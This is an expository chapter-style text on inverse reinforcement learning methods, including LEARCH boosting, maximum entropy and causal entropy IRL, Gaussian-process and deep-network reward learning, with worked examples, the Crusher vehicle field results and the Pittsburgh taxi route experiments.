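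The gap of 2.16 is still below the required margin of 4, so the algorithm would continue. Each further pair of rounds lowers the road's log-cost by another 1 and leaves the others at 0. The road's cost keeps falling toward 0, so the gap approaches 4 but never reaches it. This doesn't change the robot's path on the original map, but it could on another. If the road there took 20 cells, it would cost 7.36 after two rounds and the robot would leave it, but after four rounds it would cost 2.71 and the robot would stay on it. The engineer therefore decides how long a detour the robot will take by choosing when to stop training.

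Silver and colleagues contrast LEARCH with a simpler way of learning from a driver, which labels the ground under the wheels as good and nearby ground as bad. Some of that nearby ground may be good, but the driver had no reason to go there. LEARCH raises the cost of ground only if the planner's path crosses it and the driver's doesn't. It lowers the cost of ground the driver crossed only until the demonstrated path has the lowest total cost, so if a driver crosses a short stretch of rocks to avoid a long detour, the robot doesn't learn to treat rocks as good ground.

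### What the exponential adds

LEARCH keeps its costs positive without a projection or an inner round of linear MMP, because the exponential of any number is positive. The augmented costs can still be negative, because the algorithm subtracts the loss after taking the exponential. In the example, the augmented cost of the rocks reaches −1.57. This is harmless when there are only three routes to compare, but on a grid, a planner such as A* would need the same precautions as in linear MMP.

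Multiplicative steps also let costs cover a much wider range. Ten steps of size 0.5 in the same direction add 5 to an additive cost but multiply an exponential cost by 148. A robot should perhaps detour a few metres to avoid tall grass and a few kilometres to avoid a cliff, so its costs need to differ by large factors. Ratliff and colleagues think that a preference for many small costs and a few very large ones suits planning problems in robotics.

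The preference comes from a method that Kivinen and Warmuth introduced in 1997 for ordinary lists of weights, called exponentiated gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent chooses new weights w near the current weights wₜ by minimising

g · w + (1/2α)‖w − wₜ‖²,

where g is the gradient. The solution is w = wₜ − αg. Kivinen and Warmuth's method replaces the squared distance with a relative one, Σ [w log(w/wₜ) − w + wₜ]. For each weight the derivative is then g + (1/α) log(w/wₜ), and setting it to zero gives

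w = wₜ exp(−αg).

A weight that repeatedly moves in one direction soon becomes very large or very small. LEARCH applies the same kind of update to the values of a function instead of to weights. Ratliff and colleagues say a formal derivation for functions is too technical for their paper, and they argue by analogy with the weights instead.

They do prove that the update goes downhill. Suppose g(x) is the functional gradient and the learner could follow it exactly. An update of size λ changes the cost by

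v(x) = c(x) [exp(−λg(x)) − 1].

The inner product of this change with the negative gradient is

∫ c(x) g(x) [1 − exp(−λg(x))] dx.

The cost c(x) is always positive. The factors g(x) and 1 − exp(−λg(x)) always have the same sign, so their product is never negative, and the integral is positive unless the gradient is zero everywhere. A small enough step in this direction therefore reduces the objective.

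In practice, though, the learner follows a fitted function h, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the three-route example, R falls from 5 to 4.61 and then to 1.84 in the first two rounds, but rises to 2.69 in the third. That round's tree splits at 0.3 again and mistakenly lowers the cost of the rocks. If the learner had changed only the cells on the two paths, the rocks would have kept their cost and R would have fallen. Ratliff and colleagues report often seeing fast convergence in their experiments, but leave open when the fitted version should do well.

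Because it uses an exponential, LEARCH also lacks linear MMP's guarantee that the search can't get stuck in a local minimum. The objective is convex in the cost function but not in its logarithm, which LEARCH updates at each step.

### The log-linear variant

The simplest version of LEARCH fits a linear function in each round. A sum of linear functions is linear, so however many rounds the learner runs, the result is just

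c(x) = exp(w · x).

A robot can compute this quickly while driving. With least-squares fitting, the update has the form

w ← w − η A⁻¹ g,

where g is the subgradient from linear MMP without the norm penalty, η is the step size and A is a matrix that sums the products of the features over all the cells on both paths. Multiplying by A⁻¹ compensates for differences in scale between the features.

This version fails on the three-route example, just as linear MMP does. With brightness as the only feature, c(x) = exp(a + bx) can only rise with brightness, fall with it or stay constant. A road cell's cost is the geometric mean of the costs of a tree cell and a rock cell, so it is at least as high as the lower of them. Five road cells therefore cost more than four cells of whichever other type has the lower cost. The exponential makes costs positive and widens their range, but the dip in cost at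 intermediate brightness has to come from h.

With several features, however, the difference can be large. Ratliff and colleagues tried the log-linear version on a greyscale satellite image and smoothed copies of it. Linear MMP had planned almost shortest paths on this kind of input, but within six rounds the log-linear version found a cost function that reproduced the expert's behaviour on a held-out region. The smoothed copies let a weighted sum compare a cell with its surroundings and pick out a bright track on darker ground, which a single cell's brightness can't do. Linear MMP could form the same sums, but it had to keep its costs positive without an exponential. Ratliff and colleagues attribute the log-linear version's better result to its wider range of costs. It also reached a much lower objective in 20 iterations than linear MMP did in about 300, and had a lower validation loss on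 a similar problem with colour and texture features.

### Footsteps and grasps

LEARCH can also learn single decisions, where the planner scores every option and picks the best. Ratliff, Bagnell and Srinivasa applied boosting in this way to walking and grasping in their 2007 paper *Imitation Learning for Locomotion and Manipulation*. *Learning to Search* repeats both experiments with a more developed version of the method.

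For walking, an operator steered LittleDog, a small four-legged robot, over rough terrain. The learner had to predict the next foothold from 961 positions on a 31 by 31 grid. Some features described the demands on the robot, such as how far it would have to stretch and how stable it would be on the resulting triangle of supporting feet. Others described the height and shape of the ground. Each h was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 15 units.

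The operator tended to place the feet in cracks, where they held better, and the trained system did the same. On flat ground, where the terrain features had no effect, its costs reflected how far the robot could comfortably reach. Ratliff and colleagues present these results as pictures of predicted steps and cost maps, with no error rate. The system looked only one step ahead. The exponential also allowed a simpler loss function, the squared distance from the demonstrated foothold, whereas the additive version had needed a loss between 0 and 1 to generalise.

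The grasping experiment used simulated objects and a three-fingered robot hand that approached from a given direction. The learner chose the hand's rotation, the spread of its fingers and its distance from the object before closing, from 2,496 combinations. Its features described only the shape of the object close to the fingertips and palm. For the loss, Ratliff and colleagues measured the distance between the fingertips in the predicted and demonstrated grasps, matching the fingers in whichever order gave the smallest total, so two settings that put the fingers in the same places counted as the same grasp.

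To test the method, Ratliff and colleagues trained it on 22 of the 23 demonstrations and predicted the remaining one. The predictions they show look sensible, and some differ from the demonstration only by a rotation that the object's symmetry makes irrelevant. In the 2007 version, they report that the system occasionally chose an unstable grasp, which they attribute to the small number of examples and the lack of any reward for holding the object. In another case, the hand gripped a shark by its fins. People avoid fins because they bend, but none of the features measured flexibility, so the system treated the shark as rigid. Boosting can't correct this kind of error because it only finds new combinations of the features it is given.

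### The Crusher vehicle

The largest test took place on Crusher, a six-wheeled vehicle that can cross ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. Such a vehicle has to weigh, for example, a long drive through bushes against a short one through a ditch, so classifying the ground as passable or impassable is too crude. Silver and colleagues explain that engineers usually set terrain costs by hand, often from dozens of features per location, and have to revisit them whenever the robot behaves poorly or its sensors change.

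Crusher used satellite images and aerial laser scans to plan routes over ground it had not yet seen. Turning this data into a cost map by hand usually took an engineer several days per site. LEARCH could use one set of hand-drawn routes to learn cost maps from any combination of the available data.

The learner had to account for how the planner worked. Crusher's planner, Field D*, produces paths that can cross a cell at any angle, so Ratliff and colleagues counted visits in proportion to the distance travelled in each cell. The planner also averaged costs over an area around the vehicle, so they spread the visits over the same area. They used mostly linear functions, with an occasional small regression tree, and adjusted the training for imperfect demonstrations.

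They first compared a learned map with an engineered one offline, for an area of about 60 square kilometres. A team member who had not worked directly on the overhead costs drew a separate set of validation routes. The loss for each planned route was the average of a value that rises from 0 on the drawn path towards 1 far from it. The loss was 0.675 for the engineered map and 0.551 for the learned one, a reduction of 18 per cent. Many of the learned map's routes must still have departed noticeably from the drawn ones.

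LEARCH became the default way to make Crusher's overhead cost maps in 2007 and 2008. *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2008) reported over 150 kilometres of autonomous driving with the method. By the time of *Learning to Search*, the total was more than 600 kilometres in official tests, plus hundreds more in other field trials. These distances show that the maps were reliable enough for regular use, but most of the driving did not compare LEARCH with another method.

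Two field experiments did compare the maps directly. At two different sites, Crusher drove the same course with each map:

| Course and map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| Course 1, engineered | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| Course 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| Course 2, engineered | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
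| Course 2, no overhead map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove 2 to 3 per cent further, but its total cost was 23 per cent lower on the first course and 15 per cent lower on the second. The highest cost it met was also far lower. On the second course, the engineered map gave a lower total cost than no map, but at one point it led the vehicle over worse ground than any it met without a map.

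The costs in the table came from Crusher's perception system, which assessed the ground from close up as the vehicle drove. Its data was much sharper than the overhead images, so it was a reasonable check on whether ground that looked easy from above really was. But engineers had built and tuned this system by hand over several years, so the scores measure risk as those engineers defined it. A low score doesn't show that Crusher took the route the demonstrators would have preferred. The same system also helped choose the path during each run. The higher speeds suggest easier ground, but one result per map and course isn't enough to tell how much the figures would vary if Crusher repeated the drive.

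Silver and colleagues later extended LEARCH to costs from the onboard sensors too. A person drives the vehicle while it records raw sensor data. Every moment of the drive becomes a training example with its own map, because the features of an object such as a bush change as the vehicle approaches it. Much of the route is out of sensor range, so only cells that the sensors have already observed contribute to the update. If engineers change the perception software, they can reprocess the old recordings and retrain without another drive. As in the experiment with 301 examples, the learner has to assume that what the driver did next was what the driver planned at that moment. That can be wrong if the driver turned back on seeing an obstacle that had been out of view.

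## The maximum entropy model of demonstrations

When people split between several routes, maximum-margin planning (MMP) can fail to favour even the most popular one. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) instead gives every path a probability and fits the probabilities to the demonstrations, so two drivers who choose different routes between the same places no longer contradict each other. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a later version of this model as the most popular formulation of IRL.

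### From feature totals to path probabilities

The model starts from Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner's average feature totals equal the demonstrator's. Many distributions over paths meet this requirement. In the three-route example, a robot can match the demonstrated brightness by always taking the road, by using Abbeel and Ng's blend of rocks and trees, or by mixing these two strategies in any proportion.

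To choose among these distributions, Ziebart and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy, which Jaynes proposed in 1957. Write p(P) for the probability of path P. The entropy of the distribution is

H = −Σ p(P) log p(P).

Entropy is zero when one path is certain and highest when all paths are equally likely. Among the distributions with the right feature totals, the one with the highest entropy makes some paths more likely than others only as far as those totals require.

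The maximisation has two constraints: the average of f(P) must equal the demonstrated totals, and the probabilities must add up to 1. Let w be the list of Lagrange multipliers for the first constraint and η the multiplier for the second. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(P) to zero gives

−log p(P) − 1 − w · f(P) + η = 0,

and therefore

p(P) = exp(−w · f(P)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−w · f(P)).

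The multipliers are the weights of a linear cost, C(P) = w · f(P), and a path's reward is −C(P). Each path's probability is proportional to exp(−C(P)). The partition function Z is the sum of exp(−C(P)) over all paths, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal costs are equally likely, and a path whose cost is higher by 1 is less likely by a factor of e, about 2.72.

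With brightness as the only feature, the matching weight in the three-route example is −0.202. The road then has probability 0.344, the trees 0.225 and the rocks 0.430, whereas Abbeel and Ng's blend never used the road. The rocks are still the most likely route because no cost proportional to brightness can be lowest for the road.

Gleave and Toyer mention another justification for maximum entropy, based on prediction. A common penalty for a probabilistic forecast is −log p(P), where P is the path that occurs. For the maximum entropy model p, this penalty equals C(P) + log Z. Its average depends only on the average feature totals, so it is the same for every distribution of paths with the right totals. Any other forecast has a higher average penalty if the paths come from p, so p has the lowest worst-case penalty.

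### Fitting by maximum likelihood

In practice the learner finds the costs by making the demonstrations as probable as possible. For a single demonstration D,

log p(D) = −C(D) − log Z.

Let c(x) be the cost of a cell of kind x, and n(x, P) the number of such cells on path P. The derivative of log Z is

∂ log Z / ∂c(x) = −(1/Z) Σ n(x, P) exp(−C(P)) = −E[n(x)],

where E[n(x)] is the expected number of visits under the current model. The derivative of log p(D) with respect to the reward of x, which is −c(x), is therefore

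n(x, D) − E[n(x)],

the demonstrated visitation count minus the expected one. For a linear cost, multiplying these counts by the features gives the difference in feature totals. At the maximum the difference is zero, so the totals match and the two definitions of the model agree. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee therefore applies too. And because log Z is convex in w, the search has no false optimum to get stuck in.

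Now give each kind of ground in the three-route example its own cost, starting at 1 per cell. The road costs 5 and each alternative costs 4, so

p(road) = exp(−5) / [exp(−5) + 2 exp(−4)] = 0.155,

and each alternative has probability 0.422. The model expects 1.69 visits to tree cells, 1.69 to rock cells and 0.78 to road cells. The demonstrator made 0, 0 and 5. The gradient therefore raises the costs of trees and rocks together, by equal amounts, and lowers the cost of the road. A single step of size 0.1 changes the costs to 1.17 for trees and rocks and 0.58 for the road, and the road's probability rises to 0.749.

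From the same starting point, the margin method corrects only the route its planner returned. If that route went through the trees, the method does not correct the cost of rocks until the planner returns a route through them in a later round. This is why LEARCH's first decision tree lowered the cost of rocks by mistake. The maximum entropy gradient includes all three kinds of ground from the start, so a tree with two splits could fit the dip at middle brightness in one round.

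With more steps, the road's probability approaches 1 but never reaches it. Since the only demonstration took the road, a larger cost gap always makes the data more probable, so no finite costs are best. The learner needs a penalty on large weights here, as MMP does. Ziebart and colleagues point out that allowing for uncertainty in feature averages from a limited sample leads to a penalty on the absolute size of each weight.

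If the demonstrators disagree, their frequencies determine the gap. If eight people in ten take the road and one takes each alternative, the fitted gap between the road's cost and each alternative's is log 8, or about 2.08. Unlike a planner, the model is sensitive to the scale of the costs. Doubling every cost leaves the lowest-cost route unchanged but makes the modelled demonstrator more consistent. When the cost per cell rises from 1 to 2, the road's probability falls from 0.155 to 0.063.

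### Summing over every path

The partition function has one term for every path, so it looks impossible to compute on a real map. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing the paths by working backwards from the goal. Let Z(s) be the sum of exp(−cost) over all paths from state s to the goal. Every such path starts with some action a that leads to a next state s′, so

Z(s) = Σ exp(−c(s, a)) Z(s′), with Z(goal) = 1,

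where the sum runs over the actions available in s. The earlier grid of 20 steps right and 20 steps down has billions of paths but only 441 positions, and this backward pass needs just one short sum for each position.

Taking logarithms, with V(s) = log Z(s), turns the recursion into

V(s) = log Σ exp(−c(s, a) + V(s′)).

Ordinary value iteration, without a discount, takes the maximum of −c(s, a) + V(s′) over actions instead. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions, so the procedure that uses it is called soft value iteration. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that with a discount factor below 1, each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most that factor, as in ordinary value iteration.

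The probability of each action follows directly:

p(a | s) = exp(−c(s, a)) Z(s′) / Z(s).

A forward pass then computes the expected visitation counts. It puts a count of 1 on the starting state and divides each state's count among its successors according to the action probabilities. The total that arrives at a state is its expected count, which the learner subtracts from the demonstrated count to get the gradient.

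Because Z(s′) includes every continuation, an action that leads to more good routes is more likely. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally costly routes, two of which share their first stretch. Their model gives each route a probability of one third, so the shared stretch has a probability of two thirds. Some earlier probabilistic methods compared actions only by the best route that follows each. Those methods give the shared stretch a probability of one half, so each of its two routes gets one quarter and the third route gets one half. They can also make the lowest-cost route less likely than a costlier one.

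Counting every route also has a drawback, because adding a near copy of one route lowers the probability of the others. If the woods in the three-route example contained two equally costly tracks instead of one, the road's probability at cost 1 per cell would fall from 0.155 to 0.109, although the road would be the same.

Loops can also make the sum infinite, even when every cost is positive. On a large open grid with four moves per cell, each extra step multiplies the number of paths by nearly 4, while a cost of 1 multiplies each path's weight by only 0.37. A cost per step above log 4, about 1.39, keeps the sum finite. Ziebart and colleagues argue that the best-fitting costs always give a finite sum if the demonstrations reach their goal in finitely many steps. Their algorithm cuts paths off at a large fixed length.

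### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

The 2008 paper tested the model on taxi drivers' route choices. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving in Pittsburgh. They represented the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions. Matching the GPS traces to this network gave about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403 trips.

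The cost was linear in 22 features, which recorded the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed level and on roads with different numbers of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. To save time and limit loops, the learner summed over a smaller set of reasonably good paths instead of all paths. Each method received a test trip's origin and destination and predicted the route:

| Method | Average share of distance matched (%) | Trips at least 90% matched (%) | Average log-probability of the real route |
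|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected speed | 72.38 | 43.12 | – |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29 | 46.56 | – |
| Action-based model, most likely path | 77.30 | 50.37 | −7.91 |
| Action-based model, lowest-cost path | 77.74 | 50.75 | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79 | 52.98 | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did better than every other method on every measure, and the paper reports the differences as statistically significant. Its advantage in route matching was modest, at about 1 to 3.5 percentage points of distance over the other learned models. The difference in log-probability is larger in effect. Assuming natural logarithms, a typical real route was almost three times as probable under maximum entropy as under the action-based model, which compares actions by the best route after each. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the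 result as nearly 80 per cent of paths predicted correctly, but that figure is the average share of distance matched. Only 53 per cent of trips matched for at least nine tenths of their length.

All the methods lacked information that drivers use. Ziebart and colleagues list time of day and weather as features to add later. Without time of day, a driver who avoided a road only at rush hour would have looked inconsistent. The later Google Maps comparison of driving routes also favoured maximum entropy over MMP.

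A probability for every route also allows predictions that a single best path can't provide. Suppose a taxi has driven from A to B and its destination is unknown. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of each possible destination is proportional to

[Z(B to destination) / Z(A to destination)] × prior probability of the destination.

If going through B is a poor way to reach the airport, the ratio for the airport is small. Ziebart and colleagues tested this with five destinations around the city. Such a system could warn drivers of trouble ahead without asking for their destination.

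### Random transitions and causal entropy

The road network was deterministic: choosing a turn always led to the same road. For random transitions, the 2008 paper used an approximation that multiplies exp(−C(P)) by the probability of each transition along the path. This can make a gamble look attractive. Suppose a robot can take a track that costs 5, or cross a river at a ford that costs 1 half the time and 20 the other half, when it gets stuck. The ford's average cost is 10.5, more than twice the track's. But its weight in the approximation is

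0.5 × exp(−1) + 0.5 × exp(−20) = 0.184,

compared with exp(−5) = 0.0067 for the track. The model therefore expects the demonstrator to choose the ford with probability 0.965. The lucky crossing accounts for almost all of the weight, as if the demonstrator could choose the outcome as well as the action.

Gleave and Toyer trace the problem to the entropy of whole paths, which combines the entropy of the demonstrator's choice of actions with the entropy of chance events in the environment. Maximising the sum favours actions with uncertain results. Osa and colleagues call the entropy from chance events "bonus entropy" and note that it can draw a policy towards the most random regions of the state space.

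Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, maximise only the first part. Their causal entropy is

Σ H(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁),

the uncertainty of each action Aₜ given the states and actions up to that moment. An action can't depend on a state that the demonstrator hasn't yet seen. The solution is again a form of soft value iteration:

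Q(s, a) = −c(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

p(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The expectation averages V over the possible next states, whereas the 2008 approximation averages exp(V). In the river example, the ford now has weight exp(−10.5) and probability 0.004. The gradient is still the demonstrated counts minus the expected counts. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the two models are identical when transitions are certain. The taxi results are therefore unaffected. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still builds on the causal version.

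The 2010 paper compared causal entropy with MMP on a simulated helicopter subject to random disturbances. The researchers produced the training data, five flights of 100 time steps each, by adding noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller. MMP learned a cost whose best controller performed poorly under the true cost, because no cost function makes such flawed flights optimal. The best controller for the causal entropy cost did at least as well as the demonstrations. The method guarantees this result when the true and learned costs are both quadratic, as they were here, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would perform with a cost of the wrong form.

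### One best path or a distribution

The two objectives have nearly the same form. For one demonstration, leaving out any penalty on the weights, MMP minimises

C(D) − min over P of [C(P) − L(P)],

and maximum entropy minimises

C(D) − [−log Σ exp(−C(P))].

The second bracket is a soft minimum of the path costs. In the three-route example at cost 1 per cell, the lowest path cost is 4 and the soft minimum is 3.14. Maximum entropy compares the demonstration with all paths, whereas MMP compares it only with the path whose cost is lowest after subtracting a loss that the engineer chooses.

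This lets the model learn from disagreement among demonstrators. When 40 per cent of people took the road and 30 per cent took each of two other routes, the margin method could not tell the routes apart. Maximum entropy gives the road a cost lower by log(4/3), about 0.29, and reproduces the observed shares exactly. Ziebart and colleagues object in the 2008 paper that MMP works poorly whenever no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. Rawat and Rust object that a margin treats the demonstration as a clear "winner", although real demonstrations are noisy and the features always leave out things the expert cared about. MMP's slack variables let a demonstration miss its margin, but they don't allow the method to infer a choice's cost from how often people make it.

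Maximum entropy gets that information by assuming a particular form of noise. Economists had used the same form since the 1980s, in models where a person always picks the best action but each action's reward includes a part the observer can't see. If these unseen parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the choice probabilities exactly match those of causal entropy. Kang proves this equivalence and concludes that the two explanations can't be told apart from recorded behaviour. A driver who takes the slower road may be making a mistake, or may know about a closure that the features omit. If neither explanation fits how the person chooses, the inferred costs can be wrong.

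MMP needs no such assumption, but it does need a loss, which lets an engineer specify that a path one cell away from the demonstration is almost correct and a path over a cliff is not. The likelihood doesn't include this information. MMP's objective also bounds the loss of the path the robot will take, whereas a model that fits a distribution well can still give the wrong path the lowest cost, as with the rocks in the brightness-only example.

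The methods also differ in how much computation they need. In each round, MMP runs an existing planner once per demonstration, and a planner such as A* may search only a small part of the map. Maximum entropy has to sum over all paths, so its backward pass covers every state that any path could use. On large problems the learner has to estimate this sum from samples.

In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues credit the 2008 model with resolving the ambiguity in feature matching by selecting a unique random policy, but they address imperfect demonstrators differently. LEARCH doesn't assume that the demonstrator maximises any reward, so it treats a failure to find costs that make the demonstration optimal as imitation error to be minimised. This is reasonable for a robot that needs one good path, but it gives no grounds for interpreting the learned costs as the demonstrator's preferences.

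Gleave and Toyer note that the exponential form can no longer be derived from matching feature totals when the reward is nonlinear. It is then simply an assumption about how people choose. Maximum likelihood still works for any differentiable reward, including a neural network, and they report that it performs well in practice.

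## Deep networks as reward functions

The maximum entropy gradient compares demonstrated and expected visits to each kind of ground, and it takes the same form whatever function turns features into costs. Ziebart and colleagues used a weighted sum. Other researchers tried logical rules, then Gaussian processes and, in 2015, deep networks. All three can represent the dip at middle brightness in the three-route example, but they differ in how many demonstrations and how much computation they need when a reward depends on many features.

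### Logical rules

In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2010) start from a large collection of simple features and join them with "and". In highway driving, for example, a reward may need to penalize driving fast near a police car without penalizing either speed or being near a police car on its own. Their algorithm, FIRL, alternates between finding a reward that explains the demonstrations and fitting a regression tree to that reward. Each leaf of the tree represents a combination of conditions, such as "brighter than 0.3 and darker than 0.7", which would pick out the road in the three-route example. The next round builds its reward from these combinations.

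Levine and colleagues compared FIRL with MMPBoost on a simulated highway with many irrelevant features. FIRL's policy chose a different action from the expert's 22.9 per cent of the time, against 27.2 per cent for MMPBoost and 27.0 per cent for linear MMP. Boosting did not improve on linear MMP here. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to the irrelevant features, which MMPBoost has no step to discard.

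However, FIRL assumes the demonstrator makes no mistakes. Given noisy demonstrations in a later test, it produced an overly complex reward that made the mistakes optimal. Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the logical combinations but used a probabilistic model that allows for imperfect choices and doesn't fix the number of combinations beforehand. They report that the model accurately predicted taxi drivers' behaviour from GPS traces.

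A weighted sum of such rules is constant within each region the rules define, so it approximates a cost that rises smoothly with slope as a series of steps. A worse problem arises when the reward depends on how many features are present, as in one of the tests below.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel is a formula for how closely the function's values at two points should agree, usually because the points have similar features. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), use one to represent the reward. Their method, GPIRL, picks a set of support points in feature space and learns a reward for each. The reward anywhere else is

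r(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ u,

where u lists the rewards at the support points, K holds the kernel values between pairs of support points, and k(x) holds the kernel values between x and each support point.

In the three-route example, let the support points be the brightness values 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, with costs of 2, 1 and 2, and the kernel be exp(−(x − x′)²/0.08). A cell of brightness 0.3, halfway between trees and road, gets a cost of 1.48. The curve passes through all three learned values and varies smoothly between them.

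GPIRL finds u by maximising the probability of the demonstrations under the maximum entropy model, plus a term that favours simple functions. It also learns a kernel weight for each feature. If a feature doesn't affect the demonstrator's choices, its weight falls towards zero, and two states that differ only in that feature get nearly the same reward.

The method slows down as the reward becomes more complicated, because a reward with more ups and downs needs more support points. Each training step inverts K, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of support points. Predicting the reward of a new state also means comparing it with every support point. The learner adjusts the kernel along with the rewards, so the search can get stuck in a poor local optimum. Levine and colleagues restart it from several random positions to reduce this risk.

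### A round of Maximum Entropy Deep IRL

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a neural network. The network is a chain of layers, each of which takes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. The algorithm starts with arbitrary weights and repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on the features of every state, which gives a reward map.
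2. Run soft value iteration on this map, which gives the probability of each action in each state.
3. Follow these probabilities forward from the starting state to get the expected number of visits to each state.
4. Compute the log-probability of the demonstrated actions, to track progress.
5. Subtract the expected visits from the demonstrated visits, state by state.
6. Send these differences backwards through the network to find how each weight should change.
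7. Change the weights slightly in that direction.

Steps 2 to 5 are the linear method unchanged. Step 6 is backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, which applies the chain rule from calculus one layer at a time. If θ is any weight in the network and L the log-probability of the demonstrations, then

∂L/∂θ = Σ [n(s, D) − E[n(s)]] × ∂r(s)/∂θ,

where the sum runs over all states s. The bracket contains all the information from the demonstrations, and the last factor depends only on the network. Researchers can therefore change the network's design without touching the planning steps. Wulfmeier and colleagues also add a penalty on large weights.

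A network with two hidden units is enough for the three-route example. Let the cost be

c(x) = a + v₁ max(0, x − t₁) + v₂ max(0, t₂ − x).

The first unit responds only to cells brighter than t₁ and the second only to cells darker than t₂. With a = 1, v₁ = v₂ = 2.5 and both thresholds at 0.5, a road cell costs 1 and any other cell costs 2.

Suppose training starts with the thresholds at 0.5 and v₁ = v₂ = 0, so every cell costs 1. The visits calculated earlier give differences of −1.69 for tree cells, 4.22 for road cells and −1.69 for rock cells. A rock cell's reward falls by 0.4 for each unit increase in v₁, so the derivative for v₁ is (−1.69) × (−0.4), or about 0.68. By symmetry, v₂ has the same derivative, so the learner increases both and the dip begins to form.

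The learner can also use backpropagation to find where the dip belongs. Suppose t₁ starts at 0.3 and v₁ is small and positive. The first unit then raises the cost of both road and rocks, and the derivative for t₁ is v₁ × (4.22 − 1.69), which is positive, so the learner moves the threshold up. Once the threshold passes 0.5, only the rocks remain above it, so the derivative turns negative and the threshold moves back. Boosting set the split by fitting a decision tree to the labels on two paths, whereas here the learner uses the differences in visits to move the threshold gradually into place. The cost function doesn't grow with each round because the learner adjusts parameters that the network already has.

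If the network is a single linear layer, r(s) = θ · φ(s), the last factor in the gradient is φ(s). The sum then becomes the difference in feature totals. This is the gradient of Ziebart and colleagues' original linear method, which is therefore a special case of the deep network model.

The linear case has no false optima, but a network with hidden layers may have them. In a general network, each hidden unit computes max(0, wx + b) and learns both w and b. The dip needs one unit with w = 1 and b = −0.5 and another with w = −1 and b = 0.5. Swapping the two units gives a second network that computes the same costs, and the road has a probability of 0.909 under both. Halfway between their parameters, every w and b is zero, so all cells cost 1 and the road's probability drops to 0.155. In a convex problem, the midpoint could not be worse than both ends. Training may therefore settle on different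 networks from different starting weights, and a poor fit could come from the search, the features or the assumed model of the demonstrator.

### Letting the network look at neighbouring cells

All the cost functions so far compute each cell's cost separately, using precomputed features. If the cost depends on what lies nearby, an engineer has to supply a feature such as "distance to the nearest wall". A convolutional layer can learn such features. It applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, around every cell of the map, so the output at each cell depends on a patch of its surroundings.

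Wulfmeier and colleagues use fully convolutional networks, which turn a map of inputs into a reward map of the same size. If every filter covers a single cell, the network computes each cell's reward from that cell's features alone. With 3 by 3 filters in two successive layers, each reward can depend on a 5 by 5 patch. Because the filters are the same everywhere, what the network learns about a pattern in one part of the map applies to the same pattern elsewhere. But the method requires the states to form a regular grid.

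### Tests with a known reward

Levine et al. and Wulfmeier et al. tested their methods on artificial problems where they had set the reward themselves. Their measure, the expected value difference, is essentially Arora and Doshi's inverse learning error. They find the best policy under the learned reward, then subtract the *true* reward it is expected to collect from what the best policy under the true reward would collect.

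Suppose the true costs in the three-route example are 1 per road cell and 2 per other cell. A learner that assigns every cell the same cost takes one of the shorter routes, at a true cost of 8 instead of 5, so its expected value difference is 3. A learner with costs of 1 and 4 takes the road, so its difference is 0. On the later map, this second learner takes the 9-cell road, at a true cost of 9, when another route would cost 8, so its difference is 1. Both research groups therefore also scored each learned reward on new random maps, in what they called transfer tests.

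Levine and colleagues introduced one of these problems, Objectworld, a 32 by 32 grid scattered with coloured objects. A cell's reward is positive if it is within three cells of colour 1 and within two cells of colour 2, negative if it meets only the first condition, and zero otherwise. The remaining colours do not affect the reward. The learner receives the distance from each cell to the nearest object of each colour, or a yes-or-no version of these distances. No weighted sum of the distances fits this reward well, because colour 2 matters only near colour 1.

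In the 2011 tests, GPIRL needed only 16 short demonstrations to find rewards that performed as well as the true one. FIRL and linear maximum entropy improved with more data but still did worse than GPIRL. Levine and colleagues also ran MMPBoost and LEARCH, and both did worse than these three methods. This is evidence against boosting when demonstrations are noisy. However, the researchers generated the demonstrations from the maximum entropy model, which GPIRL assumes and the boosting methods don't. They also say they chose problems where linear rewards would struggle.

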